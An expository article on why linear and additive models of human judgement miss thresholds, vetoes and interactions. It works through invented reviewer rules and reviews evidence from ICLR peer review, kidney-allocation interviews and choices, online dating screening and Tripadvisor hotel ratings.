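# How thresholds and interactions make linear and additive models of human judgement go wrong

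## What do linear and additive models assume about a judge?

People often judge several aspects of something and then make one overall judgement. A hotel guest rates cleanliness, location and service, then the stay as a whole; a doctor records symptoms, then estimates a risk; an admissions committee looks at test scores, grades and research experience, then chooses a candidate. Psychologists, statisticians and economists try to recover the rule that leads from the aspects to the overall judgement, and they have to assume its general form before they can fit it to data. They usually assume either a weighted sum of the scores (the linear model) or a sum of curves, one per aspect (the additive model). Both models rule out some ways of judging that people seem to use.

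Academic peer review will serve as a running example. Reviewers for the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine-learning conference, score each paper on three *criteria* (soundness, contribution and presentation) from 1 (poor) to 4 (excellent). They also give an overall rating, which ran from 1 to 10 on the 2024 form. Reviewers following the ICLR 2026 guide consider four questions (what problem the paper tackles, whether the approach is well motivated, whether the results support the claims, and how significant the work is), then recommend acceptance or rejection with one or two key reasons. The guide contains no formula for combining the answers, so each reviewer applies their own, knowingly or not.

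Kitch and Shah (2026), in *Learning What Evaluators Value*, call that formula the *preference function*. If $x_1$ is soundness, $x_2$ is contribution and $x_3$ is presentation, the preference function $f$ turns the triple $x = (x_1, x_2, x_3)$ into an overall score $f(x)$. It can describe one judge or a community. In a community, two reviewers who give the same scores on all three criteria may still give different overall ratings, so Kitch and Shah treat each observed rating as $f(x)$ plus noise. Three criteria with four levels each allow 64 combinations, so a complete description of $f$ is a list of 64 numbers, and a class of models restricts which lists are possible.

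### Weighted sums and sums of curves

The linear model has one weight per criterion and a constant:

$$f(x) = b + a_1x_1 + a_2x_2 + a_3x_3.$$

A linear model assumes that the judge trades one criterion against another at the same rate for every paper. A point of soundness is worth $a_1/a_2$ points of contribution, whether the paper is dreadful or excellent. This also constrains how the judge ranks papers. If a paper with soundness 1 and contribution 2 beats one with soundness 2 and contribution 1 (presentation being equal), then contribution has the larger weight, so a paper with soundness 3 and contribution 4 must beat one with soundness 4 and contribution 3.

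The additive model first passes each criterion through its own curve:

$$f(x) = b + h_1(x_1) + h_2(x_2) + h_3(x_3).$$

Hastie and Tibshirani (1986), in *Generalized Additive Models*, assume nothing about the shape of the curves except that they are smooth, and estimate them from the data. On a four-point scale, a "curve" is only four numbers, so there is little to smooth, and it can bend or jump between any two of them.

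The table below shows the ratings that five invented reviewers gave six papers. Every paper has a presentation score of 4, and each column heading lists soundness first, then contribution.

| Reviewer's rule | 2, 2 | 3, 2 | 4, 2 | 2, 4 | 3, 4 | 4, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum: soundness + contribution | 4 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Soundness threshold: contribution + 1, and 3 more if soundness is at least 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 8 | 8 |
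| Product: soundness × contribution ÷ 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Weakest criterion: twice the lowest score | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Soundness veto: 2 if soundness is below 3, otherwise soundness + contribution | 2 | 5 | 6 | 2 | 7 | 8 |

The weighted-sum reviewer adds one point to the rating for every extra point of soundness. The threshold reviewer adds three points when soundness rises from 2 to 3 and none when it rises from 3 to 4. An additive model can reproduce this pattern exactly, but a linear model cannot. For the threshold reviewer, the trade-off between soundness and contribution depends on the soundness score. At soundness 2, one more point of soundness raises the rating more than two more points of contribution do, but at soundness 3 it adds nothing.

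What the additive model still insists on shows up when one compares the left half of the table with the right half. The gain from better soundness has to be the same at contribution 2 and at contribution 4, because the other curves drop out of the difference:

$$f(x_1', x_2, x_3) - f(x_1, x_2, x_3) = h_1(x_1') - h_1(x_1).$$

The threshold reviewer passes this check (gains of 3 and 0 in both halves). The product reviewer fails it (gains of 1 and 1 on the left, 2 and 2 on the right), as do the weakest-criterion and veto reviewers. Decision analysts call the additive model an additive value function and the assumption preferential independence. *Data-driven preference learning methods for value-driven multiple criteria sorting with interacting criteria* (2019) gives this assumption as the reason such a function cannot represent interacting criteria.

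### Putting a link on the sum

A generalised additive model, or GAM, applies one more function to the total:

$$f(x) = F\big(b + h_1(x_1) + h_2(x_2) + h_3(x_3)\big).$$

Here $F$, the *link*, never decreases as its input rises. (Statisticians usually write the model with a function $g$ on the left-hand side and call $g$ the link; $F$ is the inverse of $g$.) In Hastie and Tibshirani's version, the analyst fixes the link before looking at the data. For yes-or-no outcomes such as acceptance, the common choice is the logistic function, which converts any total into a probability between 0 and 1.

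With a curved link, equal steps in the total no longer produce equal steps in the score. Under the logistic link, a rise in the total from 0 to 1 lifts the probability of acceptance from 50% to 73%, while a rise from 3 to 4 lifts it only from 95% to 98%. How much soundness helps therefore depends on how good the rest of the paper is, even though the total contains no interactions. The common claim that GAMs cannot take interactions into account, made for instance in *Neural Additive and Basis Models with Feature Selection and Interactions* (2026), is true of the total but not necessarily of the final score. For example, a GAM with an exponential link perfectly fits the product reviewer's six ratings in the table, because the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms.

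The analyst can also learn the link from the data together with the curves. Hastie and Tibshirani mention an early example, Breiman and Friedman's 1985 ACE algorithm, which estimates a transformation of the overall score alongside the curves for the criteria. Kitch and Shah define GAMs in this wide sense, allowing $F$ to be any non-decreasing function, including one with flat stretches and jumps. Even the veto reviewer fits this definition. The soundness curve assigns a value of −10 to a score of 2, all other values stay as they are in the weighted sum, and the link turns every total below 2 into a 2.

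A GAM still restricts how a judge can rank papers. Take a reviewer whose rating is $(3x_1 + x_2x_3)/4$, so that good writing makes a contribution count for more. Compare a solid but minor paper (soundness 4, contribution 2) with a shaky but important one (soundness 2, contribution 4). If presentation is 2 in both, the solid paper scores higher, by 4.0 to 3.5. If presentation is 4 in both, the important paper scores higher, by 5.5 to 5.0. No GAM can reproduce this reversal, whatever its curves and link. If the solid paper rates higher at presentation 2, then $h_1(4) + h_2(2)$ exceeds $h_1(2) + h_2(4)$. The presentation term is the same for both papers, so changing it for both cannot reverse the inequality. With only two criteria, the restriction is harder to see. It is called double cancellation, and a judge who never penalises higher scores can violate it only if each criterion has at least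 three levels.

### Products, surfaces and the isotonic class

The obvious remedy for a missing interaction is to add one. The product-interaction model, which is the widest class that Kitch and Shah set up in order to criticise, adds products of the transformed criteria. For two criteria it reads

$$f(x) = F\big(\gamma_0 + \gamma_1h_1(x_1) + \gamma_2h_2(x_2) + \gamma_{12}h_1(x_1)h_2(x_2)\big),$$

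and for $d$ criteria it has a term for every subset of them, $2^d$ in all. The reviewer who lets presentation amplify contribution now fits easily.

However, $h_1$ is the same curve wherever it appears, so when the other criteria are fixed, the total is a constant plus a multiple of $h_1(x_1)$. A better contribution can stretch or shrink the whole soundness curve, but it cannot change the curve's proportions. Without a link, the veto reviewer violates this restriction, because the two steps in soundness are worth 3 points and 1 point at contribution 2, but 5 points and 1 point at contribution 4.

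The free pairwise model drops the shared curves and gives each pair of criteria an unrestricted surface of its own:

$$f(x) = b + \sum_i h_i(x_i) + \sum_{i<j} h_{ij}(x_i, x_j).$$

Machine-learning researchers call a sum of pairwise surfaces a GA²M, and usually apply a link function to the sum. With two criteria, the sum can reproduce any table of scores. With three, it requires the interaction between soundness and contribution to be the same at every level of presentation. A reviewer might give an 8 if all three criteria reach 3, and a 3 otherwise. For this reviewer, soundness and contribution reinforce each other strongly on well-presented papers but have no effect on badly presented ones. A sum of pairwise surfaces cannot represent both patterns.

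A model can also include surfaces over three criteria, then four. *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (2022) calls a sum of functions of at most $n$ variables a GAM of order $n$, and notes that every function qualifies once $n$ equals the number of criteria. Once a model includes surfaces, the same function can usually be split into terms in many ways, because a surface over soundness and contribution can include part of the soundness curve. Modellers therefore need a convention for dividing the function among the terms.

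Pairwise surfaces are also hard to interpret. In *BAM*, Koike (2026) argues that standard methods learn surfaces with contours too irregular for practitioners to check against expert knowledge. He proposes allowing only a single smooth hill or valley for each chosen pair. The 2019 work on interacting criteria offers another compromise, with a "bonus" for pairs that reinforce each other and a "penalty" for pairs that overlap.

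The isotonic class takes a different approach altogether and assumes no formula. A preference function is *isotonic* if it never falls when a criterion rises:

$$f(x) \ge f(x') \quad \text{whenever } x_i \ge x_i' \text{ for every } i.$$

All five reviewers in the table are isotonic. So are the reviewer who lets presentation amplify contribution and the one who gives an 8 only to papers that are good on every criterion. The class excludes only judges who lower a paper's score when its rating on some criterion rises. Kitch and Shah consider this a minimal assumption, which seems reasonable when the criteria are themselves ratings of quality. It would be a poor assumption for a criterion like the spiciness of a dish, which a judge may like only up to a point.

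Every linear model is additive, and every additive model is a GAM, but not all of these classes are nested. Neither the product-interaction model nor the free pairwise model contains the other, because the first includes a product of all three criteria and the second allows surfaces of any shape, not just products of shared curves. A linear model can fail to be isotonic if the signs of its weights are unrestricted.

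### Thresholds, vetoes and interactions

A *threshold* is a level of a criterion at which its effect on the overall score changes abruptly. An *interaction* is present when the effect of one criterion depends on the level of another. Both are departures from a weighted sum, but an additive model can represent only the threshold. The threshold reviewer in the table has a threshold and no interaction, because soundness of 3 or more adds three points to any paper. An additive model can represent this with a single curve for soundness that jumps at 3.

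A *veto* is a threshold on one criterion below which strength on other criteria can't compensate. The veto reviewer gives a rating of 2 to every paper with soundness below 3, whatever its contribution. When soundness is 3 or higher, two more points of contribution add two points to the rating. The effect of contribution therefore depends on soundness, which makes this an interaction. The same is true of any veto, provided the other criteria affect the ratings of papers that pass.

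An additive model can partly imitate a veto with a big enough penalty. Suppose the soundness curve drops to −10 for a score of 2. Then every unsound paper ranks below every sound one, whatever their contributions. But the model predicts −8 for an unsound paper with contribution 2 and −6 for one with contribution 4. Both predictions are off the rating scale, and they differ by two points even though the reviewer gives an unsound paper no credit for contribution. Cutting predictions off at the bottom of the scale fixes both problems, but this cut-off is a link, so the model is no longer additive.

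Several named rules recur in the study of judgement. To write them down, let $t_i$ be the pass mark on criterion $i$, and let $z_i$ be 1 if $x_i \ge t_i$ and 0 otherwise. The *conjunctive* rule accepts an item only if it passes on every criterion:

$$f(x) = z_1z_2z_3.$$

That amounts to a veto on each criterion. The *disjunctive* rule accepts an item that passes on any one of them:

$$f(x) = 1 - (1-z_1)(1-z_2)(1-z_3).$$

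Kohli and Jedidi (2005), in *Probabilistic Subset Conjunction*, generalise both to a rule that accepts an item if it passes on at least $k$ criteria, that is, $z_1 + z_2 + z_3 \ge k$. They point out that with two criteria, "both passed" can be written as a product, $z_1z_2 \ge 1$, or as a sum with a cut-off, $z_1 + z_2 \ge 2$. When judges make few errors, we cannot distinguish the two from acceptance data, so whether a fitted formula contains a product term is weak evidence of how the judge thinks.

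The *minimum* or weakest-criterion rule gives a graded score:

$$f(x) = \min(a_1x_1,\; a_2x_2,\; a_3x_3).$$

Economists call the minimum rule Leontief utility. Under this rule, an item's score rises only when the criterion that limits it improves. The Cobb-Douglas rule, $f(x) = x_1^{a_1}x_2^{a_2}x_3^{a_3}$, lies between the minimum and the weighted sum. Improving any criterion always helps, but it helps more when the others are high. The product reviewer follows a rule of this kind. Its interaction is *removable*, because taking the logarithm of the ratings makes it disappear.

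### Errors that more data cure, and errors that they do not

A fitted model can miss the preference function for two reasons. The class may not contain the function, or there may be too few data to find the best member of the class. The *approximation error* isolates the first reason. For a class of models $\mathcal{G}$ it is the smallest mean squared gap that any member leaves:

$$\min_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \; \mathbb{E}\big[(g(x) - f(x))^2\big],$$

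where the average runs over the score combinations that actually occur, weighted by how often they do. The *estimation error* is the mean squared gap between $f$ and the model actually fitted, and so covers both reasons. What it adds to the approximation error is sampling error. (For linear and additive models fitted without sign restrictions the two parts simply add up.)

Suppose that soundness and contribution are each scored either 2 or 4, with all four combinations equally common, and that a reviewer gives an 8 to papers with two 4s and a 2 to the rest. The best additive model predicts 6.5 for papers with two 4s, 3.5 for papers with one and 0.5 for papers with none. It is off by 1.5 points on every paper, so its approximation error is 2.25 (1.5 squared), and more reviews would not reduce it. In simulations with two criteria, Kitch and Shah found that the error of linear regression stopped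 falling at about 400 samples when the simulated judge followed a minimum or Cobb-Douglas rule, but kept falling when the judge was linear.

Ratings are also noisy. Hastie and Tibshirani write the error in predicting new ratings as the sum of this noise and the model's distance from the true average rating. No model can remove the noise, and if there is a lot of it, a good model and a bad one may predict individual ratings almost equally well.

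Because measures of fit weight cases by how often they occur, a model can fit the data very well and still be badly wrong about cases that the data do not contain. Kohli and Jedidi fitted a logistic regression with no interaction terms to data on 569 breast tumours. They also fitted a rule that calls a tumour malignant if it meets at least two of seven criteria, where it meets each criterion with some probability. The two models fitted about equally well. For one unusual combination of cell features, however, the regression put the probability of malignancy at 0.16% and the two-of-seven rule put it above 50%. No tumour in the sample had that combination, so the data could not show which estimate was better.

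How much these errors matter depends on how the model is used. Kitch and Shah distinguish three uses: predicting overall scores, ranking items, and estimating how much each criterion matters. Success at one does not guarantee success at another. *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik, 2024) shows this for judges who really are linear and who state without error which of two items they prefer. A learner can predict new comparisons well after seeing a moderate number of them. But for many distributions of items, it cannot recover the judge's weights from a feasible number of comparisons unless it can choose which pairs to ask about.

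Prediction is also the main use of these models in recent work on AI systems, where engineers want an automatic score that agrees with human preferences. Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, had ten language models each grade answers on one quality, such as truthfulness or clarity, and trained a GAM to combine the ten grades into one preference score. The GAM explained 57.5% of the variance, against 57.8% for a small neural network that could use interactions. Interactions seem to have added almost nothing, but the preferences came from a language model playing fourteen characters, so this is weak evidence about people. Linear baselines reached 54.4%, but they used only the average of the ten grades or the best single grader, so the GAM's curves may not account for the whole difference.

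### Why additive models are popular

Friedman and Silverman argue for additive models on grounds of size, because the analyst replaces one function of many variables with several functions of one variable, each easy to plot and interpret. This greatly reduces the number of free parameters, as the counts for each class of model show. The hotel column follows the format of the Tripadvisor reviews that Kitch and Shah analyse, with one to five stars for value, rooms, location, cleanliness, service and sleep quality. The counts exclude any link function.

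| Class | Peer review (3 criteria, 4 levels) | Hotels (6 criteria, 5 levels) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 4 | 7 |
| Additive | 10 | 25 |
| Product-interaction | 14 | 82 |
| Free pairwise | 37 | 265 |
| Isotonic (one number per combination, subject to the order constraints) | 64 | 15,625 |

A model with fewer free parameters has less sampling error for the same number of reviews. The linear model's weights also seem to show directly what the judge cares about. These are good reasons to start with a simple model, but they don't show that the judge follows it. Researchers seldom check. Kitch and Shah cite a survey by Jones and colleagues of 83 papers that assumed a linear model and needed to test for linearity; 15 did so directly.

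## What shows that people judge with thresholds and interactions?

Researchers have looked for thresholds and interactions both in people's explanations of their judgements and in the judgements themselves. People can describe a threshold when they explain a judgement, but they may be wrong about how they decide. Studying their choices and ratings avoids this problem, but several different rules can usually produce the same choices and ratings. Both kinds of evidence exist for the allocation of donor kidneys, so it is a good place to start.

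### Rules that people state

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the American public between January and July 2024 for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*. They asked each participant to imagine sitting on a hospital committee that sets the rules for allocating kidneys, and discussed which facts about a patient ought to count. They then showed the participant three pairs of patients and asked who in each pair should get the kidney, and why. Each profile listed six criteria: the years of life the patient would gain, number of dependents, obesity, weekly working hours after the transplant, years on the waiting list, and serious crimes committed.

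The pairs were meant to be hard. In the first, two criteria that the participant had just called relevant favoured different patients. The other two pairs were the same for everyone and came from an earlier experiment, in which many people changed their answer when they saw the pair again. Fourteen of the 20 participants picked the same patient in one of these pairs, and 12 did in the other.

Ten of the 20 used a threshold or some other non-linear transformation of a criterion. Three treated dependents as a yes-or-no matter. One of them weighed one child losing a parent against two children losing a parent, and said that "the suffering is enormous in both situations". Four counted waiting time only when it fell in the range of five to ten years. Two would use age only to move down patients who were much older than the rest. (The waiting-time threshold owes something to the interviewers, who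 had told everyone that patients on dialysis live five to ten years on average.)

A linear model can't represent any of these rules, but an additive model can represent all of them because its curves can jump. Kitch and Shah cite the figure of 10 out of 20 as a sign that linear models miss essential parts of people's moral preferences. The figure supports that claim, but by itself it isn't evidence against additive models.

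Interactions also came up, though less often. Two participants said that a patient's children should count only if the children are young, or if the patient is young, which they took as a sign of the children's age. Another participant chose a patient with a dependent and ten years to gain over a patient with no dependents and twenty years to gain, partly because ten years is long enough for a child to become a young adult. The value of further years seems to depend here on whether there is a child to raise, and an additive model can't represent that dependence.

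Some of the stated rules cause a deeper problem, because no preference function of any kind can reproduce them. Seven participants tended to ignore small differences between the two patients, even on criteria that they considered relevant. One put years of life first and looked at dependents only if the years were close. Suppose that "close" means within three years, and take these three invented patients:

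| Patient | Years of life gained | Dependents |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 |
| B | 12 | 1 |
| C | 14 | 0 |

A beats B, because their years are close and A has more dependents. B beats C for the same reason. But C beats A, because a four-year difference is no longer close. A preference function gives each patient one number, so it cannot rank A above B, B above C and C above A. If a participant follows this rule consistently, no function in the isotonic class or any of the narrower classes can fit all their choices. It is unclear how often this matters in practice, because three pairs per person are too few to reveal a cycle.

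At the end of the interview, participants rated how well five descriptions matched the way they had decided: following their gut, avoiding regret, seeking satisfaction, applying if-then rules, and weighting each criterion and adding up. Most participants scored the last two highest, and many chose weighting as the best match. Some said they had been trying to add up weights. These answers suggest that people don't find weighted sums alien. But the same participants could say only which criteria weighed more, not by how much, and many confused the strategy they had used with the one they would recommend as policy. Keswani and colleagues concluded that the five descriptions weren't very useful, and trusted the reasons participants gave while choosing.

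The reasons participants gave are also limited as evidence. Four of the 20 participants changed their minds about something during the interview, and six expressed doubt about their own judgements. Interviews also miss any influences on a choice that participants don't mention. The sample was small and entirely American, so what was true of half the participants may not hold for half of all people. Still, the interviews show that ordinary people explaining a hard choice bring up thresholds, and sometimes interactions, without anyone suggesting those concepts.

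### Whether their choices bear the rules out

If people use such rules, a model that allows for them should predict their choices better than a weighted sum. Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, tested this on kidney-allocation choices that Boerstler and colleagues had collected from 15 people in one study and 40 in another. The patients in the first study differed in dependents, years of life gained, daily alcoholic drinks and past crimes. In the second, they differed in elderly dependents, years of life gained, years waiting, working hours and obesity.

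The model of Cousins and colleagues passes each criterion through a curve that can only rise or only fall, then adds up the results for each patient. It turns the difference between the two patients' totals into a probability of choosing the first one. Without a context criterion, this is an additive model with a logistic link. Adding a context criterion lets the model represent interactions, because the other criteria can have different curves at each of its levels. In the kidney data, the procedure allowed at most one context criterion per person, chosen by cross-validation.

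They fitted every model separately to each person, training on 70% of the choices and testing on the other 30%, and repeated this 20 times. The simulated column in the table comes from five artificial judges, whose rules they copied from the interviews.

| Model | First study (15 people) | Second study (40 people) | Simulated judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression (weighted sum) | 90% | 89% | 85% |
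| GAM with smooth curves | 87% | 84% | 88% |
| Curves with a context criterion | 90% | 90% | 89% |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |

For the real participants, allowing thresholds and interactions did not improve accuracy in one study and improved it by one percentage point in the other. The standard deviations are five or six points, so neither result shows an advantage. The GAM did worse than the weighted sum, probably because its smooth curves have more parameters than one person's choices can determine.

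A weighted sum can predict choices almost as well as a more flexible model even when the judge uses thresholds, so a small gap between the two is weak evidence against the rules people state. One simulated judge gives a point to the patient who gains more years, a point to any patient with dependents and a point to any patient who has waited more than six years, then adds random noise to the difference in points. Logistic regression predicted 74% of this judge's choices, and the more flexible model predicted 76%. Across all five simulated judges the gap was four points. Accuracy on choices between two items can miss thresholds because a prediction counts as correct if it picks the right patient, however wrong the model is about the margin. But if all the real participants judged as the simulated ones do, the weighted sum should have trailed by more than it did. Either fewer of them use thresholds,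 or their thresholds are milder, or the thresholds seldom mattered for the pairs they saw.

The fitted curves are more informative than the accuracy figures. For one participant in the first study, going from no dependents to one mattered far more than going from one to two, which is the yes-or-no rule three interviewees had described. There was also an interaction, because years of life gained counted only if the patient had no dependents. The flexible model predicted 78% of this person's choices and logistic regression 76%, with standard deviations of five and four points, so here too we can't choose between the models on accuracy.

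This match between stated rules and fitted curves is some evidence, because different people gave the explanations and made the choices. It would be stronger evidence if the two studies were independent, but five researchers worked on both, and they designed the model to be able to express the rules they had heard. They also present this participant as an illustration, without saying how many others had similar curves.

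### Deal-breakers

Thresholds matter most when they act as vetoes, and vetoes are easiest to see where people have too many options to study each one. In *Extracting multistage screening rules from online dating activity data*, Bruch, Feinberg and Lee (2016) looked for vetoes on a dating site. Users first decide whose profile to open and then whom to write to, and the site records both. The data covered more than a million interactions among nearly 2,000 people in New York and New Jersey, according to the University of Michigan's *First date?* (2017).

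A standard choice model would assign each user one weighted sum and apply it at both stages. Bruch and colleagues let the rule differ between them and include cut-offs that exclude a person whatever their other qualities. They found such cut-offs, which they call deal-breakers. Users quickly screened out obvious mismatches, then spent more time on the people who were left.

Nobody asked these users to explain their choices, so the finding doesn't depend on their insight or honesty. Recording two stages also helps with the problem, raised in the previous section, that a veto and a very large penalty can lead to the same acceptances. A researcher who sees only the final messages has to guess whether a rejected person failed a screen or lost a close comparison. With a record of which profiles users opened, the researcher can at least tell when the rejection happened.

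Screening in stages creates an interaction even if each stage is simple. The chance of receiving a message is a product:

$$P(\text{message}) = P(\text{opened}) \times P(\text{message} \mid \text{opened}).$$

Suppose that height affects only the first factor and education only the second. If users open 40% of tall people's profiles and 10% of short people's, and education raises the chance of a message after opening from 10% to 20%, then education adds four percentage points for tall people and one point for short people. The effect of education depends on height, although no user ever considered the two together. (Like the product reviewer's, this particular interaction is removable.)

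Shoppers seem to screen in a similar way. In *A Choice Model with Conjunctive, Disjunctive, and Compensatory Screening Rules* (2004), Gilbride and Allenby analysed a survey in which consumers chose among cameras with different features. Their model gives a camera no chance of being chosen if it fails a consumer's screen, and compares the remaining cameras in the usual additive way. They estimated that 92% of respondents screened on at least one feature. That share is much higher than the kidney interviews would suggest, but it is an estimate from a model with screening built in. The respondents also had several cameras to compare at a time, whereas a judge comparing only two kidney patients has little reason to screen.

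*Scaling up psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2020) found interactions in people's moral choices without specifying them in advance. It used data from the Moral Machine, an online experiment that has collected roughly 40 million decisions about whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident. The researchers fitted a simple choice model to a large subset of these decisions. The model adds up a value for every character on each side and feeds the difference into a logistic function. They also trained a neural network on the same decisions and looked for the dilemmas where the two models disagreed most. With so much data, the network's predictions are less noisy than the raw choices, so a large disagreement probably means the simple model is missing something.

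The model lacked, for example, an age of responsibility. People counted crossing the road illegally less against children than against adults. A sum of separate values for being a child and for crossing illegally cannot represent this, because the penalty for crossing illegally depends on whether the person is a child. Nobody had specified this interaction in advance, so it is better evidence than a cut-off found by a model designed to find cut-offs.

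### Ratings of papers and hotels

The studies so far concern choices, but a preference function describes overall scores. The largest body of evidence on those comes from peer review. Kitch and Shah analysed 75,859 reviews of the 19,494 papers submitted to ICLR 2026. The reviews used the familiar three criteria, but the overall rating could now only be 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10.

They fitted an isotonic function to the reviews to estimate how much one more point on a criterion raises the rating. An extra point raised it by about 0.4 on average when the other two criteria were at 1 or 2, and by about 1.2 when they were at 3 or 4. In a linear or additive model, these two figures would be equal. The difference is large in practice, since 0.4 is a fifth of the distance between neighbouring ratings and 1.2 is more than half of it. Reviewers seem to give little credit for better writing or a more important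 result when a paper is weak in other respects.

A second result comes from the way they fit the function. Their procedure minimises the squared error on the reviews plus a penalty for departing from the nearest linear model:

$$\text{error on the reviews} + \lambda \times \text{distance from the nearest linear model}.$$

With $\lambda = 0$ the function can take any isotonic shape, and as $\lambda$ grows the function is forced closer to a weighted sum. The procedure fits the function to three quarters of the data with each of 20 values of $\lambda$, from zero to infinity, and keeps the value that best predicts the remaining quarter. If reviewers used a weighted sum, $\lambda = \infty$ should predict best, because the extra flexibility of smaller values would only help the function fit noise. For ICLR 2026, $\lambda = 0$ predicted best and $\lambda = \infty$ predicted worst of the 20.

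This is strong evidence against the weighted sum, but the contest did not include an additive model, so zero could have won because the curves bend, because the criteria interact, or both. Only the comparison of 0.4 with 1.2 suggests an interaction specifically, and a curved link could also produce that pattern if reviewers compress the bottom of the rating scale. Michael Birnbaum faced the same objection in his experiments on how much people like someone described by a pair of adjectives.

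Earlier years of the conference give weaker support. Kitch and Shah repeated the comparison with linear regression on reviews from 2023 to 2025:

| ICLR year | Reviews | Error of linear regression | Error of the flexible fit | Chosen $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,212 | 1.518 | 1.491 | 1/16 |
| 2024 | about 28,000 | 1.531 | 1.462 | 0 |
| 2025 | 46,748 | 1.280 | 1.257 | 0 |

The errors are mean squared errors in predicting the ratings of new reviews. The flexible model had the lower error every time, but none of the differences was statistically significant, which Kitch and Shah attribute to sample size. But their standard errors are for each model's error separately. Because both models predict the same reviews, comparing their errors review by review would be more sensitive and might show whether the difference is real. Cross-validation never came close to choosing the linear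 model in any year, which is some evidence against it, but the gains in prediction are small.

With very few data, the same procedure does choose the weighted sum. Kitch and Shah also studied evaluations of robotic arm designs, in which engineers and others scored feasibility, novelty and overall quality from 1 to 7. $\lambda$ was infinite for the evaluators with expertise in both robotics and aerospace, who supplied only 89 evaluations. This doesn't show that these experts add up weighted scores, because the procedure could hardly have found anything else with so few evaluations.

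Hotel ratings bend in a different way. From 332,349 Tripadvisor reviews written in 2019, Kitch and Shah learned a function of six criteria, then varied one criterion at a time while holding the other five at three stars. The curves rise steeply at first and flatten towards the top. Going from one star to two matters most for service, and going from four to five makes almost no difference for any of the criteria they plotted. Dreadful service can spoil an average stay, but superb service cannot rescue it. (The flexible function also predicts the overall ratings a little better than linear regression does.)

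Kitch and Shah read the flattening as diminishing returns, which an additive model can represent. But the curve would also flatten if guests followed something like the weakest-criterion rule, under which a guest's rating equals the lowest of the six scores. With the other five criteria held at three stars, raising service from one to three lifts the rating by two stars, and raising it from three to five does nothing. The two explanations predict different curves only when the other criteria are high. If those are all at five stars, the curve should still flatten under diminishing returns, but it should keep rising to the top under the weakest-criterion rule. Curves drawn only at three stars therefore show that the linear model is wrong about hotels, but not whether an additive model is also wrong.

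However, a separate set of 27,857 human reviews from ICLR 2024 shows no sign of a threshold when the reviewers are taken together. Kitch and Shah varied presentation while holding soundness and contribution at 2, and then at 3. Both curves were close to straight lines, and the curves for the other two criteria looked similar.

However, an interaction can also produce straight lines. The rating from the product reviewer in the previous section is linear in soundness whenever contribution is fixed, and only the slope changes with contribution. The straight curves of 2024 and the steepening effects of 2026 would therefore both appear if the reviewers' average rating behaved roughly like a product.

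### What pooling judges does

Kitch and Shah learn a function that averages over a conference's thousands of reviewers. This averaging affects thresholds and interactions differently.

Suppose that every reviewer accepts a paper if its soundness $x$ reaches a personal cut-off $T$ and rejects it otherwise. The average of these all-or-nothing judgements is the share of reviewers whose cut-off is no higher than $x$:

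$$\bar f(x) = P(T \le x).$$

If a third of the reviewers have their cut-off at 2, a third at 3 and a third at 4, then the share who accept is 0 at soundness 1, one third at soundness 2, two thirds at soundness 3 and 1 at soundness 4. The pooled function is a straight line even though every reviewer has a sharp threshold. The near-linear human curves from ICLR 2024 are therefore weak evidence about individual reviewers. A jump in a pooled curve would be stronger evidence, because it could arise only if many reviewers shared a cut-off.

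Suppose each reviewer also has a cut-off on contribution and accepts only papers that pass both cut-offs. Each cut-off is 2, 3 or 4, and there are nine reviewers, one for each combination. The table shows how many reviewers accept each paper.

| | Soundness 1 | Soundness 2 | Soundness 3 | Soundness 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Contribution 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Contribution 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
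| Contribution 4 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 |

Each row is again a straight line, so the thresholds have vanished. The interaction has not. One more point of soundness wins over one reviewer at contribution 2 and three reviewers at contribution 4. When the two cut-offs vary independently of each other, as they do here, the average is exactly a product:

$$\bar f(x_1, x_2) = P(T_1 \le x_1) \times P(T_2 \le x_2).$$

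The cut-offs of real reviewers are probably related, since someone who is strict about soundness may be strict about everything. In the extreme case, each reviewer applies a single cut-off to both criteria, and a paper passes if its lower score reaches that cut-off. The pooled function for many reviewers with vetoes then depends only on the lower score, as it would for one reviewer who follows the weakest-criterion rule.

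The interaction survives in the intermediate cases too. To measure it, take the gain from raising soundness from $x_1$ to $x_1'$ when contribution is at the higher level $x_2'$, and subtract the gain from the same improvement at the lower level $x_2$. For reviewers with two vetoes, the difference works out as

$$P(x_1 < T_1 \le x_1' \text{ and } x_2 < T_2 \le x_2'),$$

the share of reviewers whose cut-offs both lie in the range of the improvement. A share can't be negative, so reviewers with vetoes never cancel one another out.

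They can be cancelled by reviewers of the opposite kind. Some judges may follow the disjunctive rule, under which one pass is enough. Let $z_1$ and $z_2$ mark passes on soundness and contribution, as before. If half of the reviewers demand both passes and the other half are content with one, and the cut-offs are the same in both halves, the average is

$$\tfrac12 z_1z_2 + \tfrac12(z_1 + z_2 - z_1z_2) = \tfrac12(z_1 + z_2),$$

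which is additive. Not a single reviewer adds anything up, and an additive model fits the pool without error. When a pooled function shows no interaction, it is therefore still possible that the individual judges have strong ones.

It is safer to infer from a non-additive average that some of the individual judges are not additive. An average of additive functions is always additive, whatever the shape of their curves, because the curves for each criterion can be averaged separately. If all the ICLR reviewers had additive preference functions on the rating scale, the pooled effect of an extra point could not have tripled from 0.4 to 1.2. At least some of them must judge in a way that is not additive on that scale.

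This argument assumes that every combination of scores comes from the same mix of reviewers, which may not be true. Harsh reviewers might give mostly 1s and 2s and change their overall rating only slightly for each point, while generous ones might give mostly 3s and 4s and change it a lot. The pooled effects would then be small among weak papers and large among strong ones, even if every reviewer used a weighted sum. Kitch and Shah's analysis would not detect this, because it treats differences between reviewers as noise unrelated to the criterion scores.

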